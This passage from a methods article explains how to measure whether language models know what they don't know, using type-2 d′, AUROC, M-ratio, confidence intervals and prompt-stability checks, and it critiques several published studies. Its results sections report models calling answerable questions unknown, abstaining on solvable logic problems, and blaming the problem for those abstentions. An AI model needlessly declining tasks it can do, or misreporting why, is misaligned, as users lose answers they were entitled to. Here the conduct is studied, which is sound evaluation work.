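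AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so it does not assume that they are normally distributed and does not change if the model is more inclined overall to reply "Yes". Suppose D is 0.97 for every correct answer and 0.92 for every wrong one. At temperature 0 the model would reply "Yes" to every question because both values are above the threshold, so the four-count table would show no discrimination. The AUROC would still be 1 because every correct answer has a higher score than every wrong one. AUROC can therefore exaggerate how useful the model's reply is to someone who sees only "Yes" or "No", so it should not replace the table.

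A high AUROC does not mean D can be read as a probability of being correct. In the same example, D is 0.92 for answers that are all wrong. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy, and it can be good even when sensitivity is absent. Cacioli describes a model that reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time. Its calibration error is near zero, but its confidence cannot help a user find the wrong answers. Li and colleagues score their separate confidence task by calibration alone, so a model could get a perfect score on it by reporting its average accuracy on every question.

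Many commercial services do not reveal token probabilities. With these services, the tester can estimate D by asking the meta question 20 times at a temperature above 0 and taking the share of "Yes" replies. The estimate moves in steps of five percentage points, which is too coarse for small differences. At a D of 0.97 the model would reply "Yes" about 19 times out of 20, and at 0.92 about 18 times.

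Asking a model for a number takes less computation but gives coarse scores. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to answer questions and then state their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers made up between 78% and 92% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 different values. This produces many ties, so the AUROC gives little information about differences among answers that all received 95. The models also stated their confidence after answering, in the same reply, so they were rating an existing answer rather than forecasting whether they would be right.

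Cacioli used another continuous signal, the log-probability of the answer. It comes from the direct question and measures how strongly the model favoured the words it produced, so it can't replace a judgement from the other conversation. If probabilities are unavailable and repeated sampling costs too much, the four-count table and d′ are enough.

### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

AUROC removes response bias, but it still depends on how well someone performs the task. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of a person who guesses at random between two options. Half of the guesses are correct, but only by luck, so the person has no way to tell them from the wrong ones. Low sensitivity here reflects a lack of evidence rather than poor self-monitoring.

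Meta-d′ is an attempt to allow for this in tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. The researcher begins with the ordinary type-1 d′, which measures how well the person tells the two kinds of sentence apart. The next step is to imagine an ideal observer who uses all of the available evidence when rating confidence, and to find the type-1 d′ that this observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings that the real person gave. That value is meta-d′. Since it has the same units as the type-1 d′, the two can be divided:

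M-ratio = meta-d′ / type-1 d′

An M-ratio of 1 means the confidence ratings reflected all the evidence behind the decisions, and 0.7 means about 30% of it was lost.

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, recommend this method for language models wherever it applies. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on three two-choice tasks, with 10,000 to 20,000 trials in each. One task was to detect whether the word "the" had been removed from a sentence. GPT-5's type-1 d′ was more than twice that of either other model. Its M-ratio was also higher, but the data were inconclusive about whether the difference was large enough to matter in practice. GPT-5 ran at its default "medium" reasoning effort while DeepSeek ran in a non-thinking mode, so the comparison isn't purely between non-reasoning models.

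The method does not fit most paired tests. "Which city does David Soul come from?" has no pair of alternatives for the model to tell apart, so there is no type-1 d′ to divide by. Park and colleagues rejected meta-d′ for this reason. Cacioli used it in an earlier version of the same paper, then withdrew it. The earlier analysis treated "correct" and "wrong" as the two alternatives, so it calculated both halves of the ratio from the same table of correctness and confidence. This makes the ratio close to 1 almost automatically, and any departure from 1 mainly reflects the unequal widths of the two curves. In Cacioli's data, the M-ratios closely followed the slopes described above, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

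Dai and Wang's definitions appear to have this problem. They calculate both the type-1 and type-2 hit rates as the share of correct answers with confidence above a threshold, using a different threshold for each. One of their main findings is that a scale from 0 to 20 gives a higher M-ratio than a scale from 0 to 100. By Cacioli's argument, that difference may reflect the shape of the confidence distribution rather than how much of the available evidence the model used.

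A tester who wants an M-ratio could rewrite the questions with two options each, but lucky guesses would then create more false omissions than with four options. The correction is imperfect even in two-choice tasks. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures on data from human participants. Most depended only weakly on bias, but many depended strongly on task performance, and none had every desirable property. Rahnev left out a version of type-2 d′ because it makes mistaken assumptions about the curves.

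For open-ended answers, Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with a measure from information theory. It is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that the confidence signal removes:

normalised information = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

H is the entropy of correctness, which is highest when the model is right half of the time, and I is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing the confidence reduces that entropy. In the four-count tables, Model A's judgements remove about 18% of the uncertainty about whether its answers are right, and Model B's remove about 2.5%. Small samples inflate the figure, so Cacioli repeatedly shuffled the confidence scores among the answers, calculated how much information appeared by chance, and subtracted it. The measure ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC did on both question sets, so a tester who already has AUROC may gain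 little by adding this measure.

Neither of these measures makes models of very different accuracy fully comparable. Choosing suitable questions is a more dependable solution. Psychologists often adjust the difficulty until participants perform equally well before comparing their confidence. Likewise, a tester can choose question sets on which the models have similar accuracy, or report how the result changes between easier and harder sets.

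### Empty cells

If a model never replies "No" to a question it gets right, its hit rate is 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. The common solution is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts before calculating the rates. Dai and Wang do this, and it changes little when the counts are large. For example, it lowers Model A's d′ from 1.34 to 1.32.

The correction can make a model appear sensitive when it is not. Suppose a model answers 180 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and replies "Yes" to all 200. Adding 0.5 to each count gives a hit rate of 180.5/181, or 99.7%, and a false-alarm rate of 20.5/21, or 97.6%. The resulting d′ is 0.79, higher than Model B's, even though this model's replies don't distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones. The two rates differ because adding half a question has a larger effect in a group of 20 than in a group of 180.

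Adding amounts proportional to each group's size avoids this. In the example, the tester would add 0.9 to each of the two counts for correct answers and 0.1 to each of the two for wrong answers. Both rates are then 99.5%, and d′ is 0, as it should be. If a model always gives the same reply, it is better to say so than to report any corrected value.

When only one cell is empty, d′ depends on the sample size. Suppose a model replies "Yes" to all 180 questions it got right and to 17 of the 20 it got wrong. With 0.5 added to each count, d′ is 1.81. If the model had got 1,800 questions right and replied "Yes" to all of them, with the same replies to the 20 it got wrong, d′ would be 2.49. AUROC needs no such correction, but a tester who reports d′ should state which correction they used and publish the original counts.

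### Repeated samples

If the tester asks each question several times, they can use fractions to combine the replies into one table. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in four of five attempts and replies "Yes" to the meta question in two of five. Since the answers and judgements are not paired, the tester can multiply their shares. The question adds 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 to a, 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 to b, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 to c and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 to d, for a total of one question.

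Repeats do not increase the number of questions. Suppose Model B gave the same ten unknown judgements, and the same answers, in all five runs. The tester would have 35 omissions out of 50 "No" replies. Treating the 50 as independent would give a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 81%, but the evidence still comes from ten questions, so the interval should be much wider.

### Confidence intervals

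The Wilson interval works well for a share based on few cases. With k cases out of n, p = k/n and 1.96 as the multiplier for 95% confidence, the limits are:

[p + 1.96²/(2n) ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 1.96²/(4n²))] / (1 + 1.96²/n)

The Wilson interval for Model B's omission share (7 out of 10) runs from about 40% to 89%, and the interval for Model A's share (20 out of 80) runs from about 17% to 35%. The textbook formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable in small samples. If all ten of Model B's unknown judgements had been omissions, it would give an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval would run from 72% to 100%.

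For d′, an approximate standard error is:

√[H(1 − H)/(n₁ × φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F)/(n₂ × φ(z(F))²)]

Here H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of correct and wrong answers, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve at the given point. The 95% interval is 0.96 to 1.72 for Model A and −0.02 to 1.48 for Model B. Most of the uncertainty about Model B comes from its false-alarm rate, which is based on only 20 wrong answers.

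The data do not establish that Model B discriminates less than Model A. If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, the difference of 0.61 would have an interval from −0.23 to 1.45, which includes zero. With ten times as many questions in the same proportions, the interval would be 0.35 to 0.88, which would support the conclusion that Model B discriminates less. For accurate models, the number of wrong answers limits the test, so adding harder questions helps more than adding easy ones.

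A bootstrap gives intervals for any of the measures, including kappa and AUROC. The tester draws questions at random from the original set, with replacement, until the new set is the same size, then recalculates the measure. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Cacioli used 2,000 repetitions, and Dai and Wang used 10,000. Each time a question is drawn, the tester must include all of its repeated replies, and when two models answered the same questions, each draw should use the same questions for both. Small counts can leave a cell empty in some of the new sets. Model B, for example, has only three questions in the "No" and wrong cell. About 5% of the new sets would contain none of them, so the tester must apply the correction for empty cells within every repetition.

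None of these intervals accounts for grading errors. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), Cacioli found in a human spot-check that an automatic grader had missed 30% of the correct answers, but argued that this lowered the scores uniformly and did not change the order of the conditions. A later check of the data showed that the grader had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, largely because some models wrote longer replies. After the grading errors were partly corrected, the Mistral model's normalised information fell from 0.328 to 0.206, and its rank fell from first to third of four. The new bootstrap interval was 0.189 to 0.226, well below the old value.

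Grading errors distort d′ most when the model is accurate. If a grader marked one in ten correct answers as wrong, regardless of the model's judgement, Model A's d′ would fall from 1.34 to about 1.20. Model B's would fall from 0.73 to about 0.47, because the 38 answers marked wrong would include 18 correct ones. Model B's judgements would then appear almost unrelated to whether its answers were correct.

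### What to report

A report should always contain the four counts, the accuracy, the "Yes" rate and one measure designed to be free of response bias. AUROC is the better choice if the token probabilities are available; otherwise, type-2 d′ is the practical choice. Readers can use the counts to calculate the other yes/no measures and to see when a striking percentage is based on only a few questions.

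For Model B, the entry could read: "173 yes/correct, 17 yes/wrong, 7 no/correct, 3 no/wrong; accuracy 90%; 'Yes' rate 95%; type-2 d′ 0.73 (95% interval −0.02 to 1.48), no correction for empty cells." If the report also gives the omission share, it should include the interval and the number of unknown judgements, as in "70% of 10 (40% to 89%)".

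## How stable the "unknown" judgement is

An omission matters only if the model would repeat its "No" when asked again. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and when asked whether it knows the answers, it usually replies correctly, with "Yes" for those 900 and "No" for the other 100. If each judgement has a 5% chance of being reversed, the tester will see about 45 false omissions among 140 unknown judgements, an omission share of 32%. With a 10% chance, the share would be 50%. A tester who asked each question once could not tell this model from one that really misjudges what it knows.

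Park and colleagues warn that when a model gives "Yes" and "No" similar probabilities, small fluctuations can change the recorded reply. In their untrained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the scores for both right and wrong answers clustered in an ambiguous middle range. For many of those questions, a slight change in wording may turn a "Yes" into a "No".

### Estimating the noise

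The simplest check is to ask every meta question twice, in separate conversations, and count how often the two replies differ. This share is the flip rate. If every question has the same chance e of getting the model's less usual reply, the two replies differ when exactly one of them is the unusual one:

flip rate = 2e(1 − e)

e = (1 − √(1 − 2 × flip rate)) / 2

A flip rate of 18% gives an e of 10% if all questions are equally unstable, but real questions are not. If the judgement were a coin toss on 36% of the questions and never changed on the rest, the flip rate would still be 18%, but the average e would be 18%. Asking each question twice therefore gives only a range for the average e, here 10% to 18%. It takes more repeats to show whether the noise is spread across all the questions or comes from a few.

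The direct question needs the same check, because a model may answer correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Suppose 10% of the judgements and 5% of the direct results independently differ from the usual ones. Even if the usual judgement always matched the usual result, a single judgement and a single result would disagree on 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 14% of the questions.

The tester should also compare two different wordings of the prompt, because repeating an identical prompt doesn't measure the effect of wording. If the judgements differ on 2% of the questions when the prompt is repeated and on 15% when it is reworded, wording accounts for roughly 13 percentage points of the difference.

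The direction of the changes also matters. If 140 of 150 changes go from "Yes" to "No", the model is probably applying a stricter threshold under the new wording. If 75 go each way, the new wording has changed individual judgements without making the model more cautious overall, and a single reply is weak evidence about any of those questions.

### Small changes to the prompt

In *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025) measured how such changes affect six methods of detecting what a model doesn't know. They tested Llama 3 models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, along with Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. The test questions were 1,000 items from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic subjects, and 1,000 from HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. They used another 1,000 from each to set thresholds and train a classifier.

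The researchers made four kinds of change to the prompt: inserting extra spaces, putting a typo in one word, shuffling the answer options so that the correct one always moved, and adding one worked example. The worked examples were very easy questions, such as the capital of France, which the researchers assumed would not alter what the model knew.

Each method either accepts a question as known or rejects it as unknown. To compare two prompts, let A₁ and A₂ be the sets of questions accepted under each, and R₁ and R₂ the sets rejected. The researchers used these measures:

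- Overlap of accepted questions (IoU, for "intersection over union") = |A₁ ∩ A₂| / |A₁ ∪ A₂|
- Overlap of rejected questions = |R₁ ∩ R₂| / |R₁ ∪ R₂|
- Combined overlap = the harmonic mean of these two, which is low if either of them is low
- Decision consistency = the share of all questions that both prompts accept or both reject

For example, suppose the model rejects 60 of 1,000 questions under each of two prompts, and 40 of these are the same. The overlap of rejected questions is 40/80, or 0.50, and the overlap of accepted questions is 920/960, or 0.96. The combined overlap is 0.66, but decision consistency is 0.96. Like raw agreement, decision consistency is high whenever the model accepts almost everything under both prompts. The overlap of rejected questions is the most relevant figure for a study of unknown judgements.

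The table gives the combined overlap between the original and changed prompts for Mistral 7B on MMLU.

| Method | When it rejects a question | Spaces | Typo | Shuffled options | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The model's answer has a low probability | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| Stated probability | The model states a low chance that its answer is right | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
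| Hidden states | A classifier reads the model's internal activity and predicts that it doesn't know | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| None of the above | The model picks this added option | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| More information | After answering, the model says it needs more information | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.04 |
| Self-reflection | After answering, the model labels its answer false | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

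Even extra spaces changed many decisions. The results hardly varied with the random choice of typo, shuffle or example, so they are not due to a few unlucky edits.

The largest fall came in the "more information" method. Its combined overlap for Mistral was 0.74 with extra spaces but only 0.04 with a worked example. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 0.86 and 0.09. The example ended with the answer "No" to whether the model needed more information, and the models probably copied that answer. Of the questions that Mistral rejected under either prompt, it rejected only about 2% under both. A worked example in a meta prompt could have the same effect, so it is safer to leave examples out.

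The overall score can stay steady even when individual decisions change. Zhao and colleagues calculated an F1 score for how well each method found the questions that Mistral got wrong. Self-reflection scored 0.50 with the original prompts and averaged 0.50 across the spaces, typos and shuffled options, even though shuffling the options changed the decision on 37% of the questions. Likewise, two wordings could give a tester the same omission share but largely different omissions.

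The answers can also change when the decisions do not. The token-probability method made almost the same decisions for Mistral with a worked example as without one, but Mistral gave the same answer to only 68% of the questions accepted both times. A tester who repeats only the meta question would miss these changes in the answers.

Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Within the Llama family, the consistency of token probability rose slightly with size, but that of "none of the above" was highest in the 3-billion-parameter model and lower in the 70-billion-parameter one.

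Zhao and colleagues stress that they evaluate the probing methods, not the consistency of the models. This distinction is clear for the trained classifier, but less clear when the method is to ask the model and record its reply. None of the six methods is a paired test. Three of them ask the model about its answer while that answer is still in the conversation, so the results do not show how stable the model's replies to a meta question would be in a new conversation.

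Extreme rejection rates also produce some of the lowest scores. On HellaSwag, the stated-probability method accepted almost every question for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with or without extra spaces. Almost every decision was therefore the same, but the combined overlap was 0 because the two small sets of rejected questions had no questions in common.

Badly chosen thresholds caused part of the problem. Some were so high (up to 0.98) that nearly everything was rejected, or so low (down to 0.01) that nearly everything was accepted. The researchers then replaced unreasonable thresholds with 0.5. For Mistral's stated probabilities on HellaSwag with extra spaces, this removed an extreme rejection rate and raised the combined overlap from 0.24 to 0.53, but individual decisions became less consistent, with decision consistency falling from 0.87 to 0.73.

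### Different ways of asking

Different methods agreed even less often. The stated-probability and "none of the above" methods agreed on whether Mistral knew the answer for 54% of MMLU questions but only 7% of HellaSwag questions.

The 7% agreement follows almost entirely from how often each method rejected questions. The stated-probability method rejected 99.4% of them and "none of the above" rejected 6.8%, so agreement had to fall between 6.2% and 7.4%, whichever questions each method rejected. The result shows that the two methods had incompatible thresholds, but it cannot show whether they would have ranked the questions differently.

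Park and colleagues' comparison of formats has a milder version of this problem. For the three untrained Qwen2.5 models, the correctness of the direct answer, the reply to the meta question and the use of "I don't know" all agreed on only 29% to 35% of the TriviaQA questions.

The last two columns below, calculated from the published rates for each result, show the agreement expected if the three results were unrelated and the highest agreement those rates allow.

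| Model | All three agree | Expected if unrelated | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.45% | 24% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 28.87% | 18% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.93% | 20% | 47% |

The three results are weakly related. Much of the disagreement arises because the model claims knowledge more readily in some formats than in others. The 7-billion-parameter model replied "No" to the meta question so much more often than it used "I don't know" that those two formats had to conflict on at least 53% of the questions. An unknown judgement from one format is therefore weak evidence of what the model would do in another.

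### Limits that models set for themselves

Researchers usually choose the questions, but a model can also write tasks that it judges to be within or beyond its abilities. In *Line of Duty*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) asked five models released in 2024 to write 450 tasks they could do and 450 they could not. The tasks covered functional limits, missing or incoherent context, ambiguity, ethics and time. An impossible task might require more computation than the model could manage, or refer to events after its training ended.

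The researchers removed malformed tasks and gave each model 400 of its possible tasks and 400 of its impossible ones. The model had to either complete each task or declare it infeasible and choose a reason from a list. The researchers set the temperature to 1 for writing the tasks, to make them varied, and to 0 for attempting them. They ran the whole procedure with a plain prompt and a more elaborate one.

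Accuracy was the share of tasks on which the model kept to its original position. It ranged from 70% to 80%, with GPT-4o and Mistral Large at 80%. The abstract says that even leading models are unsure of their abilities "more than 80% of the time", but this appears to be a mistake, since the models changed position on 20% to 30% of tasks.

Even that range overstates how often the models changed their judgement of whether a task was feasible, because Kale and Nadadur also counted it as a disagreement when a model called a task infeasible both times but gave a different reason. Their published scores imply that the models changed the feasibility judgement itself on roughly 9% to 21% of the tasks, depending on the model and prompt.

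All five models tended to reject tasks they had written to be possible but at the edge of their functional abilities. But four of the five tended to attempt tasks they had written to be impossible because of missing or incoherent context. The study cannot fully separate changed judgements from poor task-writing. A model trying to write an impossible task may accidentally write an easy one, and completing it would then be the right response.

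*Mirage of Mastery* (Kale, 2026) tested whether models changed their judgements when a task was altered. Four models each wrote 34 tasks in each of four technical fields and confirmed that they could do them. Kale made three altered versions of every task by replacing technical terms, translating the instructions and changing the numbers by about 15%. Experts checked that the altered tasks were still feasible. The share of altered tasks that the models then judged infeasible ranged from 46% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 79% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

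Kale attributes this to memorisation, arguing that the models were confident about the originals because they had seen similar problems in training. But the alterations went well beyond rewording, and the models judged the altered tasks under a different prompt from the one used to confirm the originals. Giving them the unaltered tasks under the new prompt would have shown how much of the change came from the prompt. Kale also reports that pairs of versions received different judgements 32% to 51% of the time, but this includes pairs with the original. A model that accepted the original and rejected all three altered versions would give different judgements for 50% of pairs, despite treating the altered versions identically.

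### Disagreement as a sign of not knowing

If a model gives one answer to a question and a different answer when guided through it in steps, at least one of the answers is probably wrong. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this instability to decide when a model should abstain. The paper tests nine models on 1,433 questions from six collections, each question requiring the model to combine several facts.

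One question was which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The direct prompt contained only the question. One decomposed prompt told the model to find the founding members, then their capitals, then the northernmost capital, and the model worked through these steps in a single reply. Another version sent each step as a separate request. The researchers checked every set of steps by hand, so errors in the steps should not have caused the disagreements.

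Agreement between the direct answer and the single-reply version ranged from 11% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the MuSiQue collection to 94% for GPT-5.1 on Mintaka. Among the correct direct answers, Madhwal and colleagues divided the number that agreed with the decomposed answer by the number that did not. On Mintaka, this ratio was 42 for GPT-5.1 and 2 for Mistral 7B. They interpret this as evidence that agreement is a stronger sign of correctness in larger models.

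Much of that difference is a base-rate effect. GPT-5.1's two answers agreed on nearly all of the questions, so most of its correct answers would be on those questions anyway. Based on the published figures, GPT-5.1's direct answer was correct about 90% of the time when the two answers agreed and 31% when they did not, compared with 67% and 23% for Mistral 7B. In both models, the direct answer was about three times as likely to be correct when the two answers agreed.

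The researchers made the model abstain whenever the two answers disagreed, and compared this rule with asking "Are you sure?" and with a prompt with examples of "I don't know". For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the Bamboogle collection, disagreement separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.63 for the follow-up question and 0.60 for the "I don't know" prompt. But for GPT-5.1 on the CRAG collection, asking "Are you sure?" scored 0.74 and the better of the two disagreement rules scored only 0.67, because the model often repeated the same wrong answer.

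Disagreement between a model's direct and decomposed answers is better evidence of an error than of missing knowledge. The Llama model's accuracy on Bamboogle rose from 45.5% with direct questions to 72.4% when the prompt supplied the steps, so it often had the facts but did not combine them. If it called such a question unknown, its judgement would be accurate for the direct prompt but wrong for the decomposed one. Decomposition also makes the model write out intermediate answers, and GPT-5.1 ran with medium reasoning effort. The method can help identify fragile answers in a paired test, but it does not replace repeating a short factual question under the original conditions.

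Repeating the direct prompt alone misses many errors. Madhwal and colleagues sampled seven direct answers to each question and made the model abstain unless at least four had the same meaning. The answers this rule rejected were usually wrong, but it accepted most of the wrong answers. A model can be consistently wrong, so repetition helps identify noise but cannot show that an answer or a judgement is right.

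### What to repeat before a mismatch counts

A tester can first send the original meta and direct prompts twice for every question. With 1,000 questions, a flip rate of 10% can be estimated to within about two percentage points, which is precise enough to show whether variation between repeated runs could explain the omissions.

The next step is to write five versions of each prompt. The meta prompts should set the same threshold for "Yes", require the same reply format and contain no worked examples. Changes to the threshold or format belong in a separate comparison, because they may justify a different judgement.

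A reasonable rule is to treat a question as a candidate omission only if the model replies "No" to at least four of the five meta prompts and answers at least four of the five direct prompts correctly. The tester should then recheck the candidates with five new versions of each prompt. The table shows how often a question would pass the meta-prompt part of this rule, assuming replies to different wordings are independent.

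| Chance of "No" with one wording | Passes one round | Passes both rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05% | Less than 0.001% |
| 30% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 19% | 4% |
| 90% | 92% | 84% |

One round removes nearly all occasional slips but leaves in about a fifth of the judgements that are close to random, so the new wordings are worth the extra requests. These wordings need to differ by more than a word or two, because close paraphrases will tend to produce the same reply.

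The tester should report the "No" rate for each wording, the two flip rates and the number of omissions that remain after both rounds. Questions that fail the rule should stay in the results under a separate heading, such as "unstable". Removing them would leave mostly questions on which the model has a clear tendency, which would make its judgements look more sensitive than they are.

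## How often and why models correctly answer questions they called unknown

Models often correctly answer questions they have called unknown. Park and colleagues measured this on TriviaQA with three commercial models and several open ones, before giving the open ones any extra training. In the most extreme case, Llama 3.2 3B replied "No" to the meta question for 85% of the questions and then answered 52% of those correctly.

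The last column of the table follows from the published rates.

| Model | Questions called unknown | Correct among these | Correct among "Yes" questions | Share of all correct answers called unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 7% | 54% | 88% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4% | 77% | 93% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18% | 82% | 96% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46% | 39% | 46% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 82% | 33% | 46% | 77% |
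| Qwen2.5 7B | 64% | 41% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 81% | 46% | 48% | 80% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85% | 52% | 61% | 83% |

The commercial models have the highest omission shares but produce far fewer omissions. Per 1,000 questions, Gemini would produce about 28 omissions, GPT-5.2 about 40 and Claude about 146, compared with about 450 for Llama.

An unknown judgement is informative only if the model does worse on those questions than on the ones it claimed to know. Gemma, an open model from Google, did almost equally well on both, so its unknown judgements were almost uninformative. Llama's were only slightly more informative. Claude was wrong on 4% of the questions it claimed to know and 18% of those it called unknown. It still answered most of the unknown questions correctly, but was about four times as likely to get them wrong. GPT-5.2's error rate also rose about fourfold, from 12% to 46%.

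Claude and GPT-5.2 had almost identical type-2 d′ scores (0.95 and 0.94), so Claude's much higher omission share doesn't mean that it judged its knowledge less well. The share is higher because Claude answered more questions correctly and was readier to say "No". If GPT-5.2 had kept its hit and false-alarm rates but been as accurate as Claude, its omission share would have been about 73% instead of 54%.

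The share also changes with the questions, so a model has no single omission share. For Qwen2.5 7B, the published scores imply a share of 41% on TriviaQA, but about 26% on WebQuestions and 16% on NQ Open, two other sets of factual questions. The model's accuracy fell in the same order, from 50% to 37% to 22%.

Omissions persist in larger open models. Park and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 14B, and their scores imply that it called about 65% of the TriviaQA questions unknown and answered about 59% of those correctly. It was right on about 87% of the questions it called known, so its judgements were much more informative than Llama's. However, it still called more than half of the questions it could answer unknown.

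The evidence about non-reasoning models comes mainly from the open models, because the reasoning settings for the three commercial models are not published. The commercial models date from late 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

### Results from AwarenessBench

AwarenessBench covers 18 models, but omission shares cannot be calculated from its knowledge-boundary scores. These are raw agreement scores, so a model that calls too many questions unknown can score the same as one that calls too few unknown.

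The benchmark's random baseline for this task is also too low. Li and colleagues give it as 20.2 out of 100, but random "Yes" and "No" replies would score about 50. A model could therefore score 40, well above the stated baseline, with judgements that were worse than random. The 20.2 may be the score of a model that guesses the answers and always claims to know them.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model to score above 50 on all 15 of the benchmark's tasks, including this one. It also had the highest overall score, 66.1, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 64.2 and GPT-5 Thinking with 63.6. All three reason before replying, and the overall score includes tasks such as planning and understanding other people's beliefs, so it is not evidence about omissions in non-reasoning models.

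Li and colleagues also tested 36 people and found that even the lowest-scoring group beat the median model by 50.6% on self-awareness. The comparison left out two of the four self-awareness tasks because they did not suit people. For one of the remaining two, recognising one's own writing, the researchers appear to have set the human score at 100% after a pilot test. Much of the human lead could come from that task rather than from better judgements about knowledge.

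### Removing the "Unknown" option

*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could solve problems on which they had abstained. Three models were given 1,000 logic problems, each with a list of facts and a statement that was either true or false. Half the problems came from FLD, which uses artificial facts and needs up to 20 steps of deduction. The other half came from FOLIO, which people wrote in ordinary language. Half the statements in each set were true.

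The models first chose between "True" and "False". In a separate run, they could also choose "Unknown", or "Uncertain" for FOLIO.

| Model | Problems | Accuracy with two options | Accuracy with "Unknown" added | Chose "Unknown" | Correct answers lost per 100 "Unknown" replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% | 60 |
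| GPT-5.4 nano | FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% | 58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% | 57 |

The researchers then asked each model to choose between "True" and "False" on the problems it had answered "Unknown". The models chose correctly about 66% of the time. Their accuracy ranged from 52.5%, for GPT-5.4 nano on FLD, which was statistically indistinguishable from guessing, to 83.4%.

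Since a guess has a 50% chance of being right, 66% accuracy does not mean that the models knew 66% of the answers. Suppose that a model always gets a problem right if it knows the answer and otherwise guesses:

accuracy = known share + (1 − known share) × 0.5

known share = 2 × accuracy − 1

With the unrounded accuracy of 66.1%, the known share is about 32%. It ranges from 5% to 67% across the six combinations of model and problem set. A model may have partial evidence that gives it a 66% chance of answering each problem correctly, without being certain of any answer. The 32% would then measure how far its accuracy exceeds chance, not how many answers it knew, so Ling and colleagues' description of it as a strict lower bound is too strong.

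The follow-up prompt may also have raised the accuracy. The researchers kept the model's first attempt in the conversation and told it to pay more attention, adding that the problem "can be reasoned out based on objective factors". "Unknown" had meant that the facts did not settle the matter, so they were telling the model that its first answer was wrong. They also gave it a second attempt at the reasoning, so a correct answer then does not show that the model had the answer when it chose "Unknown".

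The first two table columns come from separate conversations, so comparing them avoids this problem. When "Unknown" was added as an option, the models gave about 57 fewer correct answers for every 100 times they chose it. If their success on the other problems did not change, they would have answered about 57% of the problems they called unknown correctly in a new conversation. The same correction for guessing would then give a known share of only about 15%, half the published estimate. The result is similar for all three models and both problem sets.

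Accuracy from guessing may not be 50%. A model that can't derive a statement from the facts may choose "False" when "Unknown" isn't an option. If it always did so, and 60% of the statements it had called unknown were false, it would score 60% without working out any of them. Reporting accuracy separately for true and false statements would reveal this.

One published example shows how a model could correctly answer a question it had called unknown. The facts imply that Jack is human and include the premise that he is "either a human or a phone". The model must judge the statement that Jack is a thing and an iPhone. The reference answer is "False", which follows only if "either … or" means that he cannot be both. GPT-5.4 nano reasoned that nothing in the facts made Jack an iPhone and chose "Uncertain", which is sensible if he could be both. When "Uncertain" was no longer an option, it chose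 "False". The change may be due more to the options than to what the model knew.

Another example is better evidence of a lost answer. When GPT-5.4 nano had two options, it linked five facts to prove that a character called Kendra was "presidential". When "Unknown" was added as a third option, the model found the last link in the chain but failed to derive the fact it depended on, and chose "Unknown".

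### What the models said about their abstentions

Ling and colleagues also asked the models whether they had chosen "Unknown" because the problem was too difficult for them or because it gave too little information for anyone to answer it. The models selected the second reason in 94.6% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and problem set, although every problem had an answer.

The researchers describe this as a gap between the models' abilities and their descriptions of themselves. But the models were originally asked whether each statement was "true, false, or undetermined given the facts", so answering "Unknown" already meant that the facts were insufficient. A model that then attributed its answer to the problem was only repeating it, and could not have attributed it to its own limits without contradicting itself. The result shows that the models were wrong about the problems, but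 it is weak evidence about their ability to recognise their own limits.

A better version would offer four choices from the start: "True", "False", "The facts do not settle it" and "I cannot work it out". If a model still chose the third option for a solvable problem, it would be wrongly attributing its failure to the problem without having already given an answer that implied this.

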